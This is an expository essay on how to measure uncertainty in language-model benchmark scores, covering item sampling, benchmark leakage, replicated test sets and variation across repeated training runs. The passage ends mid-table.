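Only checkpoints are products of training, and a report usually covers one checkpoint per recipe. A company could list the seeds for a frozen recipe, but it can't list the runs of next year's recipe, because nobody has collected the data or chosen the model size.

A test set therefore supplies a frame for measuring how a checkpoint does on that test set. It may also support claims about similar questions, depending on how its items were chosen.

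### Three ways to treat the items

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat a benchmark as a fixed, finite population. On this view, model A's accuracy is the share of the 1,000 items it gets right. Its accuracy is uncertain only when evaluators save money by testing it on a sample of the items, as the ore buyer assays a sample of the ore.

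Their method uses the results of earlier models to predict the new model's chance of success on each item, $\hat p_j$. It then draws items one at a time, favouring those whose results are hard to predict or would most improve the predictions. If a draw picks item $I$, which had probability $q_I$ of coming up, and the model's mark on it is $z_I$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the draw contributes the estimate

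$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{z_I-\hat p_I}{q_I}.$$

The first part is the predicted score on the whole test, and the second corrects it. Suppose the predictions average 60 per cent, but the model would score 79 per cent on the whole test. The method divides each sampled item's prediction error by that item's chance of being drawn, so every item counts equally in the long run and the correction averages 19 points. Bad predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate. In experiments, the method matched the interval width of simple random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions.

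Wu and colleagues deliberately make no claim about questions outside the test set. They write that curated tests often include unusual or adversarial cases and "need not represent a superpopulation of user queries".

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes the opposite approach and assumes the items were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. This lets evaluators study the skill behind the answers, but some uncertainty remains even when the model has answered every item. The paper also allows for items that come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, several questions share one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. For one model from Anthropic, where Miller works, the standard error was 0.44 points under the ordinary formula and 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping.

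The benchmark accuracy that NIST defines fits the finite-population view, and its generalized accuracy fits Miller's. A formula from Zhang, Cai and Chen's paper helps to explain why the two intervals differ in width. Let the model's chance of success vary from item to item with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the model answer each of $n$ items $k$ times. The variance of the average score is

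$$\frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term comes from luck in answering and the second from luck in which items the test contains. Benchmark accuracy keeps the same items, so only the first term counts. Generalized accuracy needs both. For a checkpoint that averages 79 per cent on 1,000 items, with $\sigma^2$ assumed to be 0.10, the margins are:

| Answers per item | 95% margin for benchmark accuracy | 95% margin for generalized accuracy |
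|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.6 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.5 points | ±2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.0 points |

Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the marks by $\sqrt n$, which gives a margin of ±2.5 points with one answer per item. According to NIST, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also fitted a statistical model, in which each AI model has an ability and each item has a difficulty, to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The statistical model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the items.

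On small tests the common formula errs in the other direction. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true success rates. With 100 items, the standard 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a model gets all 20 items right on a 20-item test, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model might miss some of another 20 items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For 20 right out of 20, both give a range from about 84 to 100 per cent.

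### Where the items come from

Miller's formulas would be exact if somebody had numbered all the questions in the population and drawn some at random. No such list exists for general knowledge, mathematics or programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a typical alternative. That benchmark asks a model to fix real faults in software. People screened its 500 tasks, which come from 12 open-source Python projects. The result is a judgement sample, and its item population is an imaginary set of tasks that the same people would have accepted from similar projects. A firm with private code in another language can't tell from the interval how well the model would do on its code.

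In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) borrow a remedy from software engineering, the operational profile, which is a description of how often users will bring each kind of task. Suppose a checkpoint answers 90 per cent of billing questions correctly and 50 per cent of technical ones. It would score 70 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each, but 82 per cent on a help desk where four questions in five concern billing. If its successes there were independent, it would get through ten customers without a mistake only about 14 per cent of the time. The help-desk manager can estimate a profile from last month's records, but benchmarks rarely come with one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that Miller implicitly assumes the test items match real use.

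Test writers often filter for difficulty by keeping the items that an existing model gets wrong, but the model would usually get some of those right. When the same model tries them again, its score rises without any improvement in the model, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (November 2026) describes a case in which this effect looked like the benefit of training. The experiment trained a small language model in several rounds on problems made from computer programs, and the first round appeared to help on the original exam. The paper then reports results on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs that had not been selected based on the starting model's answers. After the first round, success fell by 37.1 points on the 194 items that the starting model had got right and rose by 3.8 points on the ones it had missed, for an overall rise of about 0.4 points.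 An exam weighted towards missed items would have shown mostly the gain. The fresh exam therefore corrected the original result for the first round, but it confirmed that later rounds produced real improvement.

Some test items are faulty. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending a benchmark it had helped to create. It had audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so faulty tests could have caused a large part of the remaining failures.

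OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind. After a second audit, it estimated that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a review of all 731 public tasks and a repaired version, in which current systems solve between 87.2 and 99.4 per cent of the tasks. A difference between an old score and a new one can therefore reflect repairs to the tasks as well as better models.

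### Rebuilding ImageNet

If a test's items behave like draws from a population, a second test made in the same way should give nearly the same scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this with two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years.

The new test for CIFAR-10, the smaller benchmark, had 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students did the work of the original student labellers. The candidates for the new ImageNet test were photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw these in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones, and picked those that showed the named object. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 photographs.

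Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress. Yet the ranking barely changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent and from first place to third, while the model in fourth place rose to first. A straight line described the relation between a model's two ImageNet scores well:

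$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test, $S'$ the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ the populations of images that the two procedures would produce if they ran for ever. Then

$$\text{acc}_S-\text{acc}_{S'}=(\text{acc}_S-\text{acc}_D)+(\text{acc}_D-\text{acc}_{D'})+(\text{acc}_{D'}-\text{acc}_{S'}).$$

The last bracket is the new test's sampling error. With 10,000 images, this error is at most about 1 point in either direction, which is far too small to explain the drop.

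The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, grows when researchers tune their models to the old test. Researchers had compared hundreds of ideas on the same images, and some may have won because they suited those particular images. Later models came from more rounds of such tuning but lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones, the opposite of what a growing adaptivity gap would produce. The slope of 1.11 means that a one-point gain on the old test went with a 1.11-point gain on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that tuning might still have added the same amount to every model's loss, which this comparison could not detect.

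The remaining possibility is the middle bracket, a difference between the populations. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet tests from the same pool to see how much the choice of images matters. They chose each photograph by its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class.

| New test | Average selection frequency | Average change from the old ImageNet score |
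|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every photograph | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three tests contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but the average score varied by 14 points across them. The old test's selection frequency was 0.71, so matching should have made the first new test about equally hard. The large drop in scores on that test therefore remained unexplained.

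Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set to the way its photographs were matched to the originals. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured share who said it fit its label was partly luck. They compare this to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads, by flipping every coin ten times and keeping the fair coins that happen to show ten heads. The two sets then have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads only about half the time on later flips.

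The old ImageNet photographs had already passed a strict selection, whereas the Flickr pool contained many poor examples. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a pool photograph than for an ImageNet one. In a simple mathematical model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new test is a mixture of properly matched photographs and unscreened ones. For their example pool, the unscreened share of the test is $4/(n+4)$ with $n$ judgements per photograph, which is 29 per cent for ten judgements and 9 per cent for 40.

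They then had 40 workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old test and 80.7 per cent for the new one, so the new photographs were harder to recognise. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The ImageNet results are fairly reassuring for somebody choosing between two checkpoints, because the model that did better on the old test usually did better on the new one. But the scores were much less stable than their margins of error implied. A margin of 1 point allowed for random sampling within one procedure, while a slight difference between two procedures moved the scores by ten times as much. This resembles Kerridge and Kerridge's inference gap, and here researchers have measured it. The rebuilt tests don't show, however, how much rerunning each training recipe would have changed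 the ranking.

### Rebuilding an arithmetic test

Language models raise a more serious concern than tuning, because developers train them on internet text that may include the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* using GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K that they kept private.

Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from any language model, wrote new ones that took a stated number of steps to solve. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with bigger numbers.

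The team also tested whether the new problems were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models were an especially useful control because they predated GSM8K and so could not have trained on it. They did about equally well on both tests.

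Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

To look for leakage, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggested that some developers had trained on similar problems or had chosen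 which checkpoint to release by its GSM8K score. Choosing a checkpoint this way can raise the score even if no test item enters the training data.

*VeRA* (2026) addresses the same question by putting new inputs into old problems, rather than commissioning new ones, so that a program can compute the new answers. It tested sixteen models on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and on new versions of those problems. Every model did worse on the new versions, and accuracy fell by 14.2 points on average.

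New numbers might also make a problem harder. The experiment therefore included a control, Beyond-AIME, a less widely circulated set altered by the same procedure. Scores fell 13.2 points more on AIME than on the control (95 per cent interval 9.9 to 16.4). This is good evidence that familiarity with the published problems raised the scores. But the variants cover a narrower range of new questions than GSM1k does, because they change only the inputs and keep the method of solution. Zhang and colleagues had made this objection to such variants in general.

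### Leaked items and what they reveal about training

A lower score on fresh items doesn't by itself show that the old items leaked. In *IGenBench* (2026), a test of how well models draw infographics, one model, GPT-Image-1.5, fell from 0.52 to 0.29 on 100 examples that appeared after the models' release. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could a difference in difficulty, since all the new examples came from one publisher.

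The absence of a drop is also weak evidence, because rewording can hide a model's familiarity with the source. *Test of Time* (2025) compares scores on questions about scientific papers from before and after the date when a model's training data ended. Scores didn't fall after that date when a language model had turned the papers into multi-step problems, but most did fall when the questions were fill-in-the-gap passages taken word for word from the same papers.

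Direct evidence of leaked test items comes from what models write. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, language models that have been through only the first and largest stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out both its question and its reference answer in full and neither was in the input.

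Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K. It even copied a misspelling, "examble", from one of the problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and 0.8 per cent of GSM8K. The researchers marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, and from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 points.

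That recalculation can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7 per cent, and its real ability could be anywhere between those figures. The recalculation can also miss leaked items, because a model may have trained on an item that it can't recite word for word.

Leakage also affects tests in which a model works as an agent. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the result. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

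Contamination can inflate a model's score more on hard tasks, the ones developers most want it to solve, than on easy ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculates the scores of the ten leading entries on two coding benchmarks after excluding tasks that it classifies as contaminated. Scores fell by up to 11.8 per cent of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9 per cent on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, every entry lost more than a fifth of its score on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but less than a tenth on shorter tasks.

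If a model recites a long passage from a test item, including the original misspelling, the passage almost certainly came from its training data. This inference from one checkpoint to its training is unusually firm and doesn't require a second training run. The recitation doesn't show how good the rest of the training recipe is.

Repeated runs would not expose the leak either, because every run of a recipe uses the same data, so the leak raises the scores of all its checkpoints together. Twenty runs with different seeds might score within a point of each other, yet all greatly overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar work. In the variance model, the leak raises the recipe's mean on the test items but need not increase the run-to-run variance. The head of training could correctly predict that new runs would do well on the same test and still be wrong about how well next year's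 model will serve customers.

### Secret tests

Recht and colleagues described a cleaner experiment than their own, in which the makers of a benchmark would collect one large set of items, split it at random and hide one part for several years. Both parts would come from the same population, so any difference in scores beyond sampling error would be evidence of tuning or leakage.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a design close to this. It divides 1,670 questions into a public part, a hidden part and a reserve, with the public and hidden parts drawn to be alike. For 13 models, scores on the hidden part stayed within 0.07 points of the full-test scores, and scores on the public part within 0.16 points. If a later model does much better on the public part than on the hidden part, its makers will conclude that the model trained on the public questions. Using public scores to choose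 which of many checkpoints to release could also cause a gap, though probably a smaller one. Training on other Thai legal questions should raise both scores and leave no gap.

The comparison depends on that close match. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 hidden ones. On average, the 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on the public items. The paper says that this difference isn't a test for contamination. If the public items happened to be 6 points harder, a leak that added 2 points to the public scores would still leave them 4 points below the hidden ones.

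Secrecy is hard to maintain while testing commercial models. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to the companies' servers to get answers, and trusted that the companies would not train on them. They held back a few further problems in case the companies did.

In July, NIST (2026) launched a larger programme of secret tests called the AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations supply a task and data that nobody else has, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. The first three, which NIST described as image analysis, concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos.

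Keeping the items secret should prevent leakage, but it doesn't make them a random sample of future work. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects from them, so the collection of tasks is a judgement sample too. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. NIST thinks that many more datasets might make some generalisation possible in some circumstances. More datasets would widen the range of tasks behind a score, but each developer could still submit a single checkpoint.

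## Experiments that train the same recipe more than once

Researchers can measure run-to-run variation directly by training a recipe several times with different seeds and comparing the checkpoints' scores on a fixed set of test items. If five runs of recipe A scored 79, 74, 78, 76 and 78 per cent on 1,000 items, their standard deviation would be 2 points, the figure used earlier for A and B. The choice of items can't explain the differences between runs, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones.

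A spread "across seeds" may come from repeated testing rather than repeated training, since models also use random numbers when they answer. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained models to do machine-learning research and tested them with three evaluation seeds. Their model with 14 billion weights averaged 0.42 on one test, with a standard deviation of 0.19. That spread comes from testing one checkpoint three times, and they studied training seeds in separate experiments.

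### BERT trained 25 times

Researchers have studied BERT, a language model from Google, in thousands of papers, mostly by reusing a few published checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such results describe an artifact, which is one set of weights. The results may not hold for the procedure that produced it, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the method for setting the starting weights, and the measure of error that training reduces. This distinction is nearly the same as that between a checkpoint and a recipe.

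Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times, changing the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's own chips. They also devised a way to analyse the results, the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples runs as well as items. Suppose a company has trained recipe A five times and tested each checkpoint on 1,000 items. It has a grid of marks with five rows and 1,000 columns, and it proceeds as follows:

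1. Draw five runs at random from the five, allowing repeats. The draw might give runs 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5.
2. Draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000, again allowing repeats.
3. Average the marks where the drawn rows and columns meet, counting a row or column twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat these steps many times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty in the recipe's mean score.

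With $k$ runs and $n$ items, let $r_1^*,\dots,r_k^*$ be the runs drawn and $i_1^*,\dots,i_n^*$ the items drawn. The average in step 3 is

$$\bar Y^*=\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{m=1}^{n}Y_{r_j^*\,i_m^*}.$$

BERT needs a short period of extra training, called fine-tuning, for each task. If researchers fine-tune each checkpoint several times, they first average its results.

To compare recipes A and B, the company uses the same drawn items for both and subtracts one average from the other. If it made each B checkpoint by training an A checkpoint further, it draws the two as a pair, so any random variation they share cancels out of the difference. If it trained the two sets of checkpoints separately, it draws runs from each set separately. The share of draws in which B scores worse than A is the p-value for the claim that B is better.

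The method's mathematical guarantee requires many runs as well as many items. With $k$ runs, resampling gives on average only $(k-1)/k$ of the usual estimate of the variance between runs, so with three runs the result is a third too small. With one run, step 1 always draws that run, and the method becomes the ordinary bootstrap, which leaves out run-to-run variation.

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias. They trained systems to work out which person a pronoun refers to and tested them on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's gender leaning for each occupation and the real share of men and women in that job. Accuracy varied little between seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 per cent, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with a single checkpoint could have found almost no stereotyping or a great deal, and might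 have attributed either result to BERT's design.

They then trained each checkpoint for another 50,000 steps on text with some pronouns swapped between genders. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Checkpoints varied so much that the scores before and after overlapped, but most checkpoints scored better than they had before the extra training.

They also trained 25 new checkpoints on the altered text from the start, which brought the average down to 0.19. The strength of the evidence for this further gain depends on which kinds of chance the analysis includes. Resampling only the runs gives a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gives 0.053. Resampling both gives 0.132, which is weak evidence. Twenty-five runs of each recipe were not enough to establish a further gain because the test had only 60 occupations.

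### Pretraining from 14 million to 1.3 billion parameters

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated pretraining for Pythia, a family of open models. They studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the make-up of each batch of text.

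On four of their eight multiple-choice tests, models of every size did no better than guessing, so those tests couldn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. On the other four, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size scored more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Both runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

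Runs with similar scores still answered many items differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, that means two runs of the same recipe choose the same option on about 62 per cent of items.

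*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares architectures with and without "Canon layers", small components that pass information between neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu, at Meta, trained a larger, standard model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens eight times, with a different seed each time.

Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 points on similar tests. Scores on tests that ask a model to write out an answer varied more, by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both involve finding facts in documents. The spread was still large when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, were relatively stable.

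Allen-Zhu treats a difference between architectures as meaningful only if it exceeds these swings. If the swings are gaps between the best and worst of eight seeds, this is close to the usual statistical standard. For normally distributed scores, the best and worst of eight lie about 2.85 standard deviations apart on average, and the 95 per cent margin for a gap between two single runs is $1.96\times\sqrt2$, or 2.77 standard deviations. On the same assumptions, a swing of 4 points on LAMBADA implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. By Allen-Zhu's standard, most of the differences between architectures at that size were too small to count.

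In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) separated the two sources of chance. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, going through the text 16 times. Five runs changed only the starting weights, five changed only the data order, and five changed both. The researchers measured each run's loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that follow.

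| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.0076 |
| Data order | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

A loss 0.008 higher means that the model gave each token, on average, a probability about 0.8 per cent lower. If the two sources had acted independently and their effects had added up, changing both would have given a standard deviation of 0.0105. The measured figure was lower, which fits the explanation Kim and colleagues take from earlier work, that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. But the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the figure estimated from five runs, so we can't tell from these three figures how the two sources combine.

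### Three fine-tuning runs in Greek

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), of Sophea AI in Athens, describe how a repeat run overturned their results. They wanted a model that reasoned in Greek so that Greek users could follow its reasoning. Their main starting point was an open Alibaba model that has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. They fine-tuned it on about 59,000 worked problems in Greek by training a small set of added weights.

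Scores on their 1,000-item Greek test did not improve. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more versions of it. Only then did they retrain one recipe with new seeds:

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every effect of data or training method that the researchers had measured from single runs was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

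For a test of this size, they put the usual item-sampling error at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95 per cent margin, the matching figure for run-to-run variation is $1.96\times4.4$, or ±8.6 points. An error bar based only on item sampling would omit the larger source of error.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then worked out how many runs they would have needed. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference between two recipes. The number of runs of each recipe should be at least

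$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the recipes are equally good. The 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Deming rejected calculations of this kind for analytic studies, but here the recipe is frozen and a computer can draw the seeds at random. With $\sigma=4.4$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points, the largest they had seen between single runs, takes about 11 runs of each recipe. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40, and both numbers were more than they could manage.

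Even those numbers are rough, because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of $\sigma$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, three runs of each recipe would be enough to detect the 6.3-point difference, while at the upper end the company would need about 400.

The scores may not follow a normal distribution. Two runs scored near 76 and one scored far lower, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the recipe usually works but occasionally fails, perhaps one time in three. If they are right, the recipe seldom produces a score near the average of 74. One failure in three runs is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. The training head would want to know how often runs fail and whether the team could spot a failure and start again.

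They had better evidence about the effect of a second training phase. They had trained 15 versions of the Alibaba model. Six learned only from worked reasoning, and nine also went through a second phase that mixed in ordinary instructions and conversation. The six averaged 73.6 and the nine averaged 66.7. To see how easily chance could produce this gap, they compared it with the gaps from all the ways of dividing the 15 scores into groups of six and nine, which gave a p-value of 0.0008.

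That calculation assumes that the groups differed in no other way, but they also used different versions of the training data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos exchanged labels only between runs that used the same version, there were 16 possible ways to divide the runs. The real division ranked second, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The second phase probably lowers the score, but they say that settling the question would require a planned experiment with balanced data versions.

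The effects Kirouane and Petrocheilos set out to produce were much larger than the noise. Before fine-tuning, the model didn't reason mainly in Greek on any of 1,000 Greek questions. After fine-tuning, the models from all three seeds reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A measure so close to its maximum can't vary much, as the researchers acknowledge, so the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. The original model typically used about 1,010 words per question, while the three retrained models used 132, 148 and 152. One run would have been enough to show that this recipe shortens the reasoning.

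### Five runs that settled a comparison

*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer difference in scores. ReScraper is a small language model that cleans web pages for use as training text. To test whether its output was better than UltraX's, another cleaning model, Yu and colleagues pretrained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each one's output. They averaged the results of 22 tests, each scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

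| Training text | Average of five runs | Standard deviation | Lowest or highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReScraper | 15.39 | 0.39 | lowest 14.83 |
| UltraX | 14.16 | 0.36 | highest 14.55 |

Every ReScraper run scored higher than every UltraX run. If the two texts were equally good, the chance of the ten runs ranking this way would be 1 in 252. ReScraper's average is 1.2 points higher, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.5.

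This difference is much smaller than the 3.2 and 6.3 points in the Greek sample-size calculation, but it is far better established because the runs varied so little. It is more than three times the standard deviation between runs, and under the sample-size formula, two runs of each recipe would have been enough. The largest difference between single runs in the Greek study was 1.4 times the standard deviation.

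The repeated runs support only the comparison with UltraX, which wasn't ReScraper's strongest rival at this size. FineWeb, a set of hand-written filtering rules, scored 14.65 in its single run, against 15.35 for the ReScraper run in the same table. If runs on the FineWeb text vary as much as the others, the 0.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.0, and the order could easily reverse.

Yu and colleagues also trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and ReScraper again came first. They did not repeat those runs because doing so would have taken too much processor time. One run took 26 hours at the smallest size, 240 at the middle size and 740 at the largest. Ten runs at the largest size would have taken 7,400 hours, about half of what the whole project used.

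Yu and colleagues used the score at 1.4 billion parameters to choose among several versions of ReScraper. They kept the one whose text gave the highest score, 27.35, while the others scored between 25.42 and 26.60. The highest of several scores tends to be partly luck, which is another reason a rerun would probably score a little lower. The five runs at 400 million parameters played no part in that choice, so they are cleaner evidence.

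### Why some measurements vary more than others

Two checkpoints can answer many items differently and still get nearly equal scores. If exactly one of them is right on 300 of 1,000 items, and either is equally likely to be right on each of those items, most of the differences cancel and the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points. This explains how the Pythia runs could give different answers while their accuracy stayed steady.

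Disagreements don't cancel when a single change in behaviour affects many items in the same way. In one of the Greek experiments, a new seed cut a model's success on logic items whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, while its results on the other logic items did not change. According to Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the model had begun to answer "unknown" by default and had not lost any ability to reason. The missing final lines are similar, because a model that doesn't follow the requested format can lose marks on problems it has solved. In the variance formula, this kind of shift is part of the run effect.

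Averaging over many tests reduces the variation between runs, provided that a bad run isn't bad on every test. If each of 22 tests had a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points and their variations were unrelated, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is close to what Yu and colleagues measured. Telling the same two recipes apart on a single test might have taken many more runs.

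Loss on held-out text also varies little between training runs. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining the predictions of ever more models would bring the loss down to 3.34, compared with 3.43 for making one model ever larger. That gap is 11 times the standard deviation between their runs, although the 3.43 figure moved by up to 0.02 when they repeated the estimate with new seeds. Allen-Zhu also found the loss-based measure relatively stable, but warned that it is a poor guide to ability because some architectures reach a low loss early by memorising and then do badly on reasoning.

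Measures of social bias varied widely in both studies that included them. Van der Wal and colleagues saw a large spread on gender-bias tests, but suspected that the models' actual bias differed less and that the tests were too small or badly written. In the BERT study, part of the spread came from fine-tuning, but Sellam and colleagues traced a large part to the pretraining seed. Better questions would help if the test is poor, but only more checkpoints would help if the recipe really does produce both biased and unbiased models. A developer who finds little bias in one checkpoint can't tell which is the case.

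Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, adds more randomness because the model learns from answers it generates partly at random. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to repair the missing final lines, and the share of answers without one fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent. They also trained a control with random rewards, which produced no such fall, so the improvement came from the real reward rather than the extra training. A second run with the real reward and a new seed would test how reliably the repair works.

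### Whether variation shrinks with scale

If larger models varied less from run to run, one frontier run could be better evidence about its recipe than one small run is about its own. The best argument for this is that small models are close to guessing on hard tests, so the differences between their scores are mostly luck. Allen-Zhu gave the 1.3-billion-parameter models three people's birth years and three statements such as "X was born in the same year as Y", then asked for the birth year of one of the other people. The models scored 30 to 36 per cent, about what they would get by picking one of the three years at random, so no architecture could show an advantage on that task.

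In preliminary work with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, Allen-Zhu found that several differences between recipes became clearly visible, including the benefit of adding Canon layers to standard models. This is evidence that these gaps grow relative to the noise, but the spread between seeds might have stayed the same while the gaps widened.

The measured spreads do not fall steadily with size:

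| Study | Parameters | Training | Runs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
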